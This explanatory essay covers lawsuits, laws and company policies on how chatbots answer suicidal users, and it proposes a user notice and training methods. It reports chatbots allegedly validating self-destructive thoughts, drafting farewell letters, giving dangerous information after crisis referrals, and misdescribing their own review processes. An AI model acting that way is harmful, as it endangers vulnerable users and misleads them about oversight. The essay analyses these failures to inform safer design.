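Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the complaint, as described in *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025), Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his "closest confidant". His parents allege that it validated his most self-destructive thoughts, sought to displace his family, offered to draft a suicide letter, and gave him dangerous information in the hours before he died.

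The family also alleges that OpenAI had a safer design available. According to the complaint, as summarised in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the company already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. This comparison supports the design claim, but blocking a song lyric is much easier than answering a suicidal teenager. If the technology simply ended conversations about self-harm, the design the family describes as safer would be a hard stop.

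OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's death was "not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited use for self-harm.

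OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that the chatbot kept pointing Adam towards people, while his parents can cite them as evidence that the system repeatedly detected the danger and the company let the conversation go on anyway. The number alone can't settle which reading is right, because a referral followed by dangerous help counts the same as one in the middle of a good conversation.

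The defence based on terms of use also has a practical weakness, because a rule against discussing self-harm would exclude suicidal users, the people the safeguards exist to protect, just when they disclose their intent. A jury may still give some weight to how a user got past a safeguard.

No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death. His parents' suit is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco.

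### The coordinated cases

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026. Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share, but each family still has to prove its own case. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The number of suits had reached 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

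Not all of the 33 cases concern deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a breakdown of eight early cases from the motion to coordinate them. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involved minors. Other plaintiffs survived and allege that ChatGPT fed their delusions.

A newer case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew Mathias into dark philosophical conversations and romanticised the deaths of ancient Stoics. When Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, the chatbot allegedly neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. It also allegedly helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death, much as models still wrote farewell notes in Transluce's simulations.

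The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This makes it harder for OpenAI to blame earlier risk factors, as the company does in Adam Raine's case. But some people attempt suicide without having reported suicidal thoughts, so the lack of a history doesn't prove that the chatbot was the cause. A court will have to look closely at what the chatbot wrote and how Mathias responded.

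### What courts have decided

The most important ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google, which she filed after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the suit continue. She held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care.

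It is hard to say where the line between design and expression falls in cases involving a suicidal user. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design. A sentence telling a user that their family would recover from their death is expression, but the family could argue that it came from a defect because the developer trained the model to agree with users. Plaintiffs therefore have more reason to focus on sycophancy and engagement than on one terrible message.

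Conway was not ready to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted in Futurism). She did dismiss a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

All of this came before trial, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Conway did not find that Character.AI had caused Setzer's death, and courts in California don't have to follow her. In May 2026, Google asked a court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suited to product liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

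Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and several others on undisclosed terms. A settlement is not an admission of liability, and this one meant that no appeals court would review Conway's ruling. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* lists the open questions: whether chatbots are products, how to prove causation when many factors contribute to a suicide, and whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output. It argues that the First Amendment does cover this output, in which case most negligence claims would probably fail unless the output met the demanding legal test for incitement.

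A federal judge refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide while a similar case went ahead in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling concerned only which courts could hear the claims.

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, about a harmful product (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include promoting suicide or failing to discourage it. The states also object to the models' sycophancy and to the collection of children's data.

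A state that sues over deception has to show that the company's public statements were misleading. It usually doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. An attorney general could therefore win without any court deciding how a chatbot should have answered a suicidal user. The suits give OpenAI a strong reason to be careful about what it promises, but a weaker reason to improve its chatbot's replies.

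Florida brought a similar suit in June, so nine state courts may reach different answers. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI (Rinkerman, 2026).

### What the statutes require after a disclosure

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 243, has been in force since January 2026 and covers companion chatbots. It defines these as systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition depends on what the system can do, whatever the company calls it. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, along with some video game characters and voice devices. It probably covers ChatGPT, since people use ChatGPT for company and it can retain information about them between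 conversations.

A lawsuit may test what the definition covers. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the parents of a 13-year-old girl sued Google in November over Gemini-powered search on her school laptop, and their claims include one under SB 243. They allege that the chatbot helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress, and that her parents and school received no alert. She survived. The case has since moved to federal court.

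SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" and to publish details of it. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis line "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, so the law also covers a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model.

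The bill's focus changed as it moved through the legislature. A summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a protocol for "addressing suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm expressed by a user", which concerns how the chatbot responds to a person. The final text mainly covers what the chatbot must not produce, and the only response to the user it specifies is a notice.

Another clause requires operators, from July 2027, to report each year on any protocols they have to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Read literally, this includes asking "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" The clause requires a report and doesn't clearly ban anything, but a cautious lawyer could take it as a sign that legislators want chatbots to stay silent about suicide. That would conflict with the research, which has found no significant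 harm from asking about it.

Of the three replies to Dana, the referral and engagement replies probably satisfy the law because both mention 988. The consent-based reply offers only to help her look for a crisis line, which may not be enough. The developer could meet its duty by showing a banner beside that reply, so the model wouldn't have to push a hotline after she asked it not to. The law doesn't specify how often the notice must reappear, but on a strict reading, a banner that stays hidden for two hours after it first appears could miss a second disclosure.

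Operators will also have to report how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, and the state will publish the figures. The count is a poor measure of help because most of a classifier's flags may be false alarms. A company that showed a notice after every flag could report a large number without having connected anyone to a counsellor. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits, but legislators replaced them with self-reporting, and some supporters withdrew, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

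Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. An operator may therefore have to pay for a missed notice but not for an unnecessary one. Operators that comply can still face other claims, because the statute leaves all other legal duties in place.

Other jurisdictions have chosen different duties.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires |
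|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A protocol to prevent suicide-related content, a crisis referral notice, publication and yearly reports |
| New York, AI companion law (2025) | Operators of systems that simulate a sustained human relationship | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation, and a crisis referral |
| Illinois, AI therapy law (2025) | Anyone who offers therapy, including through AI | A licensed professional must provide the therapy |
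| China, draft rules on human-like AI (December 2025) | Providers of AI that simulates human personality and emotional interaction | A human takes over the conversation when a user explicitly raises suicide, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact |

New York's duty to address suicidal ideation is closer to the wording California dropped and leaves more room for a supportive reply. The state's attorney general enforces it, and users cannot sue under it.

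The Illinois law probably doesn't stop a general-purpose chatbot from answering someone in distress, as long as its developer doesn't present it as therapy. As O'Brien and Ortutay point out, such bans don't stop people from asking. A persona like Sophie Rottenberg's "Harry" is a harder case, because the user created the therapist and the company only allowed it. A related California law, AB 489, prohibits developers from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the AI's output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

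The Chinese draft went furthest. Human takeover would answer one of the strongest objections to chatbots, that nobody is responsible for what happens next, but it would be very hard to staff. If a service of ChatGPT's size had to take over for 1.8 million people a week, for half an hour each, its workers would spend 900,000 hours a week in conversation. At 30 hours a week each, the company would need 30,000 workers, before counting false alarms. The draft would also have overridden the wishes of a user who, like Dana, doesn't want anyone else to know. The final rules may differ from the draft, so a developer in China can't rely on it.

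### Which designs are easiest to defend

A company can easily prove that its chatbot made a crisis referral by producing a log with the time and the hotline number. A supportive conversation may run to hundreds of messages, and a lawyer needs only one bad message to use against the company. That makes the hard stop attractive to legal departments. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician and co-author of the RAND study of chatbots, told O'Brien and Ortutay that risk-averse lawyers might say, "Anything with the word suicide, don't answer the question." He thought that approach would be a mistake.

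A hard stop also makes causation harder to prove. If Dana reads a hotline number, closes the app and dies that night, her sister would have to show that a longer conversation would probably have saved Dana. No study can currently support that claim, and withdrawing may do real harm while leaving little evidence of it.

The complaints themselves mostly push in the same direction.

| Complaint | What it faults | What a company might do in response |
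|---|---|---|
| Raine | Letting conversations about self-harm continue | Block them |
| Habib | Not ending the conversation or alerting emergency services | Use hard stops, or send help without consent |
| *Emma v. Google* | Sending no alert to parents or the school | Alert adults automatically |
| Shamblin | Offering clinical-style empathy, allegedly unlicensed psychotherapy | Make the chatbot less warm |

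Zane Shamblin died by suicide at 23, and his family sued OpenAI. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes the legal theories in their complaint. Besides the claim about psychotherapy, the family alleges that OpenAI had data showing his suicidal thoughts and continued anyway. On the morning he died, according to the complaint, ChatGPT answered his farewell with praise and a goodbye.

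Supporters of the engagement view would condemn that reply as firmly as anyone, but a legal theory aimed at it could also apply to a good reply. If empathy counts as practising without a licence, a chatbot that asks Dana what today was like faces more legal risk than one that recites a hotline number.

Even so, giving users a hotline number doesn't necessarily prevent a lawsuit. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI even though the company could point to more than 100 referrals in his case. The suits give developers reason to prevent a reply that researchers keep finding, in which the model gives a crisis number and then does the dangerous task as well. A developer can respond by ending the conversation, which is cheaper and quicker to build, or by making the refusal hold while the conversation continues.

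Lawsuits may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Plaintiffs will demand internal safety tests and records, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). A company that tests its model on long suicidal conversations creates evidence that it knew about each failure. If it never runs the test, it has less to hand over, though plaintiffs can then argue that it was negligent not to test. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring the tests.

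### Defensive practice and the duty to finish what one starts

Clinicians have faced this pressure for much longer. Defensive practice means choosing a test, a form or a hospital admission mainly to guard against a lawsuit. No-suicide contracts are probably an example, because a signed promise looks good in a file but no evidence supports it. Admitting a patient in a borderline case can also feel safer for the doctor, since a death at home is easier to blame on a decision than the slower harms of a hospital stay. In a study from Allegheny County, though, such patients had a higher risk of dying by suicide or overdose after admission. The study did not test whether fear of lawsuits influenced the doctors, but it shows that admission can be the more dangerous choice even when it looks cautious.

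The law also limits how far clinicians can withdraw to protect themselves, because a doctor who drops a patient in the middle of a crisis may face a claim for abandonment. Chatbot developers have no clear equivalent, so a company can copy clinicians' defensive habits without the rule that limits them. Mehrotra said that he must intervene when a patient is at high risk, whereas chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person". A company's choice also affects far more people than one doctor's, because every user gets the same design.

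Some lawyers may advise companies to offer as little help as possible, for fear that offering more creates a duty of care. That fear has a basis in American law, which generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger but does require a person who starts to help to use reasonable care. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a helper is liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the danger or if the other person is harmed by relying on the help.

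Suppose ChatGPT tells Dana her sister may receive an alert, and Dana waits for her sister to call. If the company's reviewers carelessly leave the case unread until morning, Dana has relied on help that never came. A court could find that the company owed her a duty of care, even if it would have found none had the company not offered alerts.

The doctrine is a weaker reason to do nothing than it appears. It requires reasonable care, not a guarantee that Dana survives, so a company can limit its exposure by promising only what its staff can deliver. A company also can't reliably avoid a duty by refusing to help. Conway accepted that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty, citing her many allegations about what the companies knew, and any company that runs a suicide classifier will find it hard to claim it didn't know.

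## What companies' policies say and what users should be told

A company that promises only what its staff can deliver still has to tell users what it promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors spread their promises across model specifications, protocols, help pages and terms of use. Few people will read any of these before writing that they want to die, so developers also need a short explanation that users will see.

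### Whether the chatbot keeps talking

OpenAI has the clearest rule. Under the October edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, the assistant "should never change or quit the conversation" when someone talks about their mental health. It should help the user feel heard and explore what they are experiencing. The August 2026 changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, and the list doesn't mention suicide.

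Supporters of the engagement view would welcome that rule, but OpenAI's sample replies are closer to the referral view. In one sample, a user says they have let everyone down again and might kill themselves. The approved reply expresses sympathy, suggests talking to someone they trust and gives two crisis lines, but asks no questions. Another approved reply, to a user who wants information about ways to die, ends with an offer to listen. No rule requires the model to ask directly about suicide or whether the user might act tonight, so a model could follow the Spec and still not detect that a user was about to act.

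Anthropic takes a similar position but states it less definitely. Its undated protocol on suicide and self-harm describes a model that stays supportive, refers users to trained people and encourages them to contact someone they trust. The protocol contains no rule against ending a conversation. Anthropic's tests show more clearly what it wants. In longer conversations, it checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources "without being overbearing".

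Google's written policy was a hard stop when Saltz and Leibowicz compared the companies in February 2026. But Gemini gave Hepburn crisis resources and let her keep talking, both when she hinted at suicidal intent and when she stated it explicitly. Google may have changed its approach, or its filter may stop only some messages. Gemini told her that Google had abandoned shutdowns, but chatbots are unreliable sources on their own rules.

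Of the four chatbots she tested, only Character.AI ended the conversation. The terms "suicide" and "eating disorders" stopped the chat, but "self-harm" and "depression" did not. When she only hinted at suicidal thoughts, it asked if it could ask her some questions but offered no crisis line. This is bad because it could teach suicidal users to be vague in order to keep the conversation going.

Meta and xAI mostly regulate what their models may produce. Meta gives developers an optional classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm. xAI prohibits its chatbot, Grok, from promoting or facilitating harm to human life, including the user's own. Saltz and Leibowicz list no rule from either company on whether to continue the conversation after a user discloses suicidal intent. A ban on harmful content allows a chatbot either to end the conversation immediately or to keep supporting the user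 at length.

The table compares the companies on the four decisions where the referral and engagement views differ. The entries for Meta, xAI and Google's written policy date from February 2026. The entries for Character.AI come only from Hepburn's test.

| Company | Does it keep talking? | When does it refer? | Does it ask about the danger? | Whom may it tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, by written rule | In the first reply, in its samples | It explores feelings, with no rule to ask about timing | An adult's trusted contact or a teenager's linked parent |
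| Anthropic | Yes, in general terms | In the reply and in a banner | Its tests look for clarifying questions | It describes no alerts |
| Google | No in its policy, yes in Hepburn's test | At once | No rule listed | No alerts listed |
| Meta | No rule listed | Depends on the developer | No rule listed | No alerts listed |
| xAI | No rule listed | Inconsistently, by some reports | No rule listed | No alerts listed |
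| Character.AI | No, after an explicit statement | In a pop-up, after an explicit statement | It offered to, after a hint | Unclear |

### Banners, reviewers and younger users

Anthropic's crisis banner can also appear when a user wants advice on helping someone else, or when a conversation contains fiction with strong themes of suicide, which users might not expect. OpenAI instead has the model choose the helpline. According to OpenAI, the model gives 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an international directory elsewhere. This lets the number fit naturally into a reply, but if the model leaves it out, the user may not see one at all.

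The companies are less open about who reads the conversation. OpenAI makes the most specific promise, in its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, that a conversation will not go to reviewers unless the user has been warned that ChatGPT may notify their contact. It is unclear whether this covers people who have no trusted contact, or conversations that reviewers might read for other reasons, such as a threat to someone else. The trusted contacts feature is also missing from business and university workspaces, so a student using ChatGPT through a college account can't rely on it.

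When users or other outsiders report a case to Anthropic, its procedures include judging how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is. The company doesn't say who makes that judgement or what they may do next. Its help page on crisis lines covers whether a helpline will contact the user's family or anyone else, but not whether Anthropic will. The February comparison lists no human review of conversations about suicide at Google, Meta or xAI, though people may still read them.

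Companies' rules differ more for minors than for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes automatically moving users into the teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI wants the model to urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or a crisis line. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, a teenager can disconnect from a parent's account, but the parent learns of it. xAI accepts users aged 13 and over and has a children's mode. Google had parental controls for children aged 13 and under in February, and Meta had a separate approach for teenagers.

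Anthropic excludes minors. If a user mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables it once staff confirm the age. A suicidal 16-year-old who mentions her age while explaining what is wrong could therefore lose the conversation. Anthropic has good reasons for an age limit, but it should publish what it does when it discovers that a user in crisis is a minor. It would be safest to help her reach an adult or a crisis line before closing the account.

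### Where products differ from policies

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a framework for how models should behave, and OpenAI doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly. ChatGPT's responses have sometimes differed from what OpenAI's documents describe. The Spec says the model should stay in the conversation and explore the user's feelings, but none of the ChatGPT replies that Santos and colleagues scored invited the user to continue. ChatGPT's voice mode gave Hepburn no crisis line number after an explicit statement of suicidal intent. OpenAI's trusted contact page suggests asking ChatGPT how to manage the feature, but NPR's reporters had to insist in voice mode that it existed.

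Anthropic also reported a gap in December 2025. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios, up from 56% for its previous leading model. Newer models have replaced both.

Progress has not been steady. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a technical report on the models' abilities and safety, Anthropic disclosed that they had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing its own site's system prompt (the instructions given to the model). In September 2026, its next models also had mixed safety results, which Anthropic again improved through the site's system prompt. Another company's app built on the same model doesn't receive those instructions unless its developer writes them, so users who read Anthropic's policy may expect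 protections that the app doesn't have.

In March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that Claude's crisis features were strong. Testers posing as 13- to 17-year-olds could call or text 988 directly from the platform, and Claude did not give in when they pushed back. The direct option is a step better than the banners in the February comparison. Common Sense Media still advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because the chatbot can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer the user to other help.

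The published documents don't contain all the rules. Anthropic publishes Claude's core system prompt, for example in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). But Simon Willison, a programmer who examines these prompts, found that the rules on when Claude may end a conversation are in a separate layer that isn't part of the published prompt. He relied partly on Claude's own description, which may be wrong in its details. If it is right, a suicidal user can't find out from the published prompt whether Claude might stop replying.

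### What a user needs to know

Suppose Dana has typed her first message about the weekend but hasn't sent it. Five facts could change what she does.

Users should be told that no clinician is present, because a persona like Sophie Rottenberg's "Harry" can make this easy to forget late at night.

The company's employees may read what Dana writes. People tend to assume either that nobody will ever see the conversation or that someone is already watching it. Dana may feel betrayed later if she believes the first, or wait for help that isn't coming if she believes the second.

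The company may or may not alert someone when a user discloses suicidal intent. Dana's last call to a hotline ended with the police at her door, so she will assume the company will send them too unless it tells her otherwise.

The company stores at least part of what she writes. Saltz and Leibowicz found it unclear how long companies keep such disclosures, how they analyse them and whether they train models on them. Chatbots in general lack protections equivalent to HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of medical records. OpenAI says it keeps its safety summaries for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long. In its own tests, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. OpenAI hasn't said whether users can read or correct them.

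Anthropic sends nothing to helplines or to Koko's safety-plan tool, but one of its tests uses real conversations about suicide and self-harm that people shared anonymously through the feedback button. Someone who clicks "thumbs down" on a hurtful reply may not realise that the whole exchange could be used for testing. A one-line warning beside the button would tell them.

Finally, the model will refuse some requests. If Dana learns this only when it refuses one of hers, she may take the refusal as a judgement on her. Knowing in advance won't make a refusal pleasant, but it will let her see that the same rule applies to everyone.

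### How therapists explain confidentiality

A therapist usually explains in the first session that what the client says stays private, with a few exceptions, such as a serious and immediate danger to the client or someone else, child abuse, or a court order. Many therapists also say what they would do first, such as talking it over with the client before calling anyone, and they mention the limits again when a conversation approaches one.

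Anthropic's help page has a good short explanation of how crisis lines handle confidentiality. Anthropic explains that conversations are confidential, that there is an exception for immediate, serious risk, that responders will typically try to work with the caller first, and that callers can ask each service about its own policy. A chatbot company could describe its own practice by covering the same four points.

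It would find some of them harder than a therapist does. A therapist who explains the limits will also apply them, so the client can judge whether to trust her. Dana can't meet the reviewers or see the errors of the classifier that the threshold depends on. The therapist also explains the limits before the client discloses anything, while a chatbot company may have hidden its explanation in terms of service that nobody read.

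Telling users about these limits could make them say less. People seem to confide more readily in a program when they believe no human is involved, and some crisis line callers are already careful about what they say because they fear the police. A notice that staff may read the chat could make users hold back in a similar way.

But the effect depends on what people believed beforehand. If a company never contacts the police, telling users so may encourage people to speak up who would otherwise keep quiet. None of this evidence measures how explaining confidentiality changes what people tell a chatbot.

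A company could test how privacy explanations affect disclosure by giving new users one of two truthful versions. One would list only the exceptions to privacy, and the other would also say what the company will not do. If more people who saw the second version later mentioned suicidal thoughts, the company would have evidence that reassurance encourages disclosure. Keeping the exceptions secret might lead to even more disclosures, but those users would have a false belief about who can read their messages.

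### A notice in seven lines

The notice below is for an invented American product that keeps talking and offers referral. It runs to 111 words.

> You're talking to an AI program. No clinician is reading this chat. You can talk about suicide here, and the program will keep talking and offer ways to reach a person. If our system detects serious danger, trained staff may read this chat. We'll tell you before they do. If you've named a trusted contact, we may alert them. We won't contact anyone else, including the police. We keep this chat until you delete it, and a short safety note for 30 days. The program won't help with ways to die or with goodbye letters. In the US, call or text 988 to reach a counsellor. If you may act now, call 911.

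The company should put any disclaimer in a notice beside the chat, so that the model can answer the person without one. When psychiatrists scored chatbot replies, they disagreed most about disclaimers, and OpenAI's Spec treats a reply to a suicidal user that opens with "I am not a therapist" as a violation. The notice should also correct the idea that a person is monitoring the conversation.

The second line gives users permission to mention suicide, because many people expect the word to end the conversation, and with some products it does. The line is also a promise to continue the conversation, so the company can't let a message limit cut the user off.

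The third line copies the best feature of OpenAI's approach, which is to warn users before anyone reads their conversation. It says "may" because a user who was told that staff *will* read a dangerous conversation might put off calling anyone and wait for them.

The fourth line addresses Dana's fear about the police. A company that does contact emergency services must replace that line with a sentence on when it does so, and one that serves teenagers must mention parents. The notice should link to a longer page explaining that courts can still order a company to hand over records.

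The fifth line gives a number of days because a worried person can't know how long "a limited time" is. Thirty days is only an example. A developer should keep the safety note long enough for the chatbot to connect a crisis on Monday with a strange request on Thursday, and should let the user see the note.

The sixth line names only two refusals. Nobody disputes the first, and the second is included because newer models still wrote farewell notes in simulations, so users can't assume that a chatbot will refuse to write one. The developer has to test that its chatbot does refuse before publishing the line.

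The last line puts the most urgent action where the eye ends up. The company should change the numbers to suit the user's country.

### At sign-up or in the crisis

A notice at sign-up reaches users while they can think about it. It is also the only notice that can come before the first disclosure, because a classifier can detect suicidal intent only after the user has sent the message.

People who sign up for help with a spreadsheet will click past a paragraph about suicide, and hardly any will remember it a year later. Some may also wonder why a writing tool has questions about their safety.

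The information becomes relevant in a crisis, but 111 words are too many for someone whose attention has narrowed to the pain. A block of small print can also look like a company protecting itself. Dana needs an answer first, because she has just said something very hard to say.

Users therefore need a full notice at sign-up and a shorter one after a first disclosure. The full notice should remain available through a permanent link beside the chat. After a first disclosure, the model should respond to the person and ask about suicide, while the product shows a single line such as "AI program. Staff may read this chat if there's serious danger. Who can see this?", with the question as a link. If the system then flags the conversation for review, the user should get a second message before anyone opens the conversation.

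Some users will ask the model itself about review, alerts and storage. OpenAI's Spec tells its models to treat company instructions as confidential unless someone has marked them as shareable, and sometimes not even to confirm that they exist. That rule makes sense for trade secrets but would be harmful here. A developer should mark the facts on these topics as shareable and give the model the current version. Otherwise it may avoid the question or invent an answer, as ChatGPT did when it described a human review that it could not trigger.

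### Letting users choose in advance

Trusted contacts already let adults make one choice before a crisis. A product could go further and ask:

> If you ever tell this chatbot that you're thinking of suicide, what should it try first?
>
> - Help me reach a person straight away.
> - Talk with me, and offer ways to reach a person.
> - Ask me at the time.

Dana would probably pick the second. She could also record that she prefers texting to calling and that a hotline once sent the police, so the chatbot wouldn't start by suggesting a hotline call, since that would be most likely to end the conversation. The user may also know whether the chat is replacing time with a friend or time alone, which a developer usually can't tell from a message. As with trusted contacts, the best time to choose is while the user is thinking clearly.

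One objection is that a preference recorded when a user is calm may be wrong for them in a crisis. Another is that someone who already plans to die could choose the option that brings the least interference. Also, most people never change a default, so the developer would still decide for most users.

The first two objections are reasons to limit the choices. OpenAI's Spec already ranks its rules by who may override them. No developer or user can override the rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm, but the guidance on supportive conversation, including the instruction never to quit, ranks lower and can be overridden. A choice screen could follow the same division. Users could set the tone, the kind of helpline and how soon the chatbot presses them to contact someone. They could not turn off its refusals or remove human help from the conversation, and any legally required crisis notice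 would always appear.

Teenagers should have fewer options than adults, because a 14-year-old who fears her parents' reaction may choose to involve nobody. She could still choose which adult the chatbot suggests first, such as an aunt or a school counsellor.

The chatbot should treat the recorded preference as a starting point. If Dana chose conversation in May and writes in November that she will act tonight, the chatbot can say, "You asked me to talk first, and I will. But you've told me it's tonight, so I also want a person with you now. Who could that be?"

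## Training a model to follow the chosen approach

Dana's recorded preference for conversation is useful only if the model has learned to converse well. A developer teaches this in roughly six steps: writing the rule, gathering conversations, collecting expert judgements, training the model, adding classifiers, and testing before release. Clinicians' disagreements first appear in the expert judgements, and careless training can turn them into a reply that no clinician would have chosen.

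### From a written rule to a trained model

A developer that prefers the engagement view for adults might begin its rule with "If an adult may be thinking of suicide, ask directly, keep talking, and offer one specific way to reach a person." Two raters could still apply that sentence differently, so the developer has to add examples and exceptions.

| What the user writes | What the reply should do |
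|---|---|
| "I've decided I won't be here after this weekend." | Ask about suicide and timing, offer one way to reach a person, and keep talking |
| "I've decided. It's going to be tonight." | Press for a person to be with the user now, and leave the rest for later |
| "This week has finished me off." | Respond to the bad week, and ask about suicide if anything else points to it |
| "My brother says he wants to die." | Help the user talk to the brother, and offer a crisis line that either of them can use |
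| "In chapter nine, Tom learns that his father died by suicide." | Help with the chapter without giving a crisis number, unless Tom's life starts to resemble the user's |

OpenAI calls its guides of this kind "taxonomies". They describe ideal and undesired replies, and OpenAI uses them to train its models and measure the results.

Next, the developer needs conversations to train on. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 2,000 contains signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of a million messages would yield only about 500. A developer can find more with a classifier, but the training data will lack any hints the classifier misses. Clinicians can write realistic messages to fill some of that gap, as they did for Rein and colleagues.

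For its October 2025 update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians from a network of nearly 300 who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated replies from different models, analysed them or gave general advice. Anthropic combines feedback from ordinary people with material it generates from its ideas about Claude's character. Its in-house experts advise on sensitive conversations. Anthropic also gives its training team advice from ThroughLine, the organisation that supplies the helplines in Claude's banner.

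Jafari and colleagues cite research in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. If three clinicians write those examples, the model may repeat their habits in conversations with millions of users.

The chatbot can learn from expert judgements in two ways. In training by demonstration, it practises reproducing the ideal replies. In preference training, raters compare two replies to the same message, and a reward model learns to predict which one they would choose. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher on the reward model. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

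Any classifiers should follow the same rule as the chatbot. Otherwise, the product may show a crisis banner over a chapter that the model has correctly treated as fiction. Experts label the classifiers' training data too, so their disagreements also affect the classifiers. When a test before release finds a problem, the developer can change the reward model, or patch the system prompt if there is no time to retrain.

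### Measured changes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI published three measures of how its October 2025 update changed replies about suicide and self-harm.

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate of replies in real use that fell short of OpenAI's guides | Earlier version of GPT-5 | 65% lower |
| Automated scores on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Earlier version of GPT-5 | 91% met the guides, up from 77% |
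| Clinicians' ratings of 630 replies | GPT-4o, an older model | 52% fewer undesired replies |

The first two figures show that ChatGPT followed OpenAI's own rule more closely, which is the aim of training, but not that the rule is right or that users were safer. The 65% also includes the effect of other safeguards OpenAI introduced at about the same time, such as moving sensitive conversations to safer models, so it can't all be attributed to training.

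In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had trained ChatGPT further to help it use warning signs that build up over time. Safe replies in difficult suicide and self-harm tests improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

Anthropic publishes the rates for the model alone and for the model with the system prompt from its own site. The scores below show how often the model behaved appropriately throughout a simulated conversation about suicide or self-harm. The first two rows are from the report on Claude Sonnet 5, and the others are from the later report on Claude Fable 5.1.

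| Model | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 90% |
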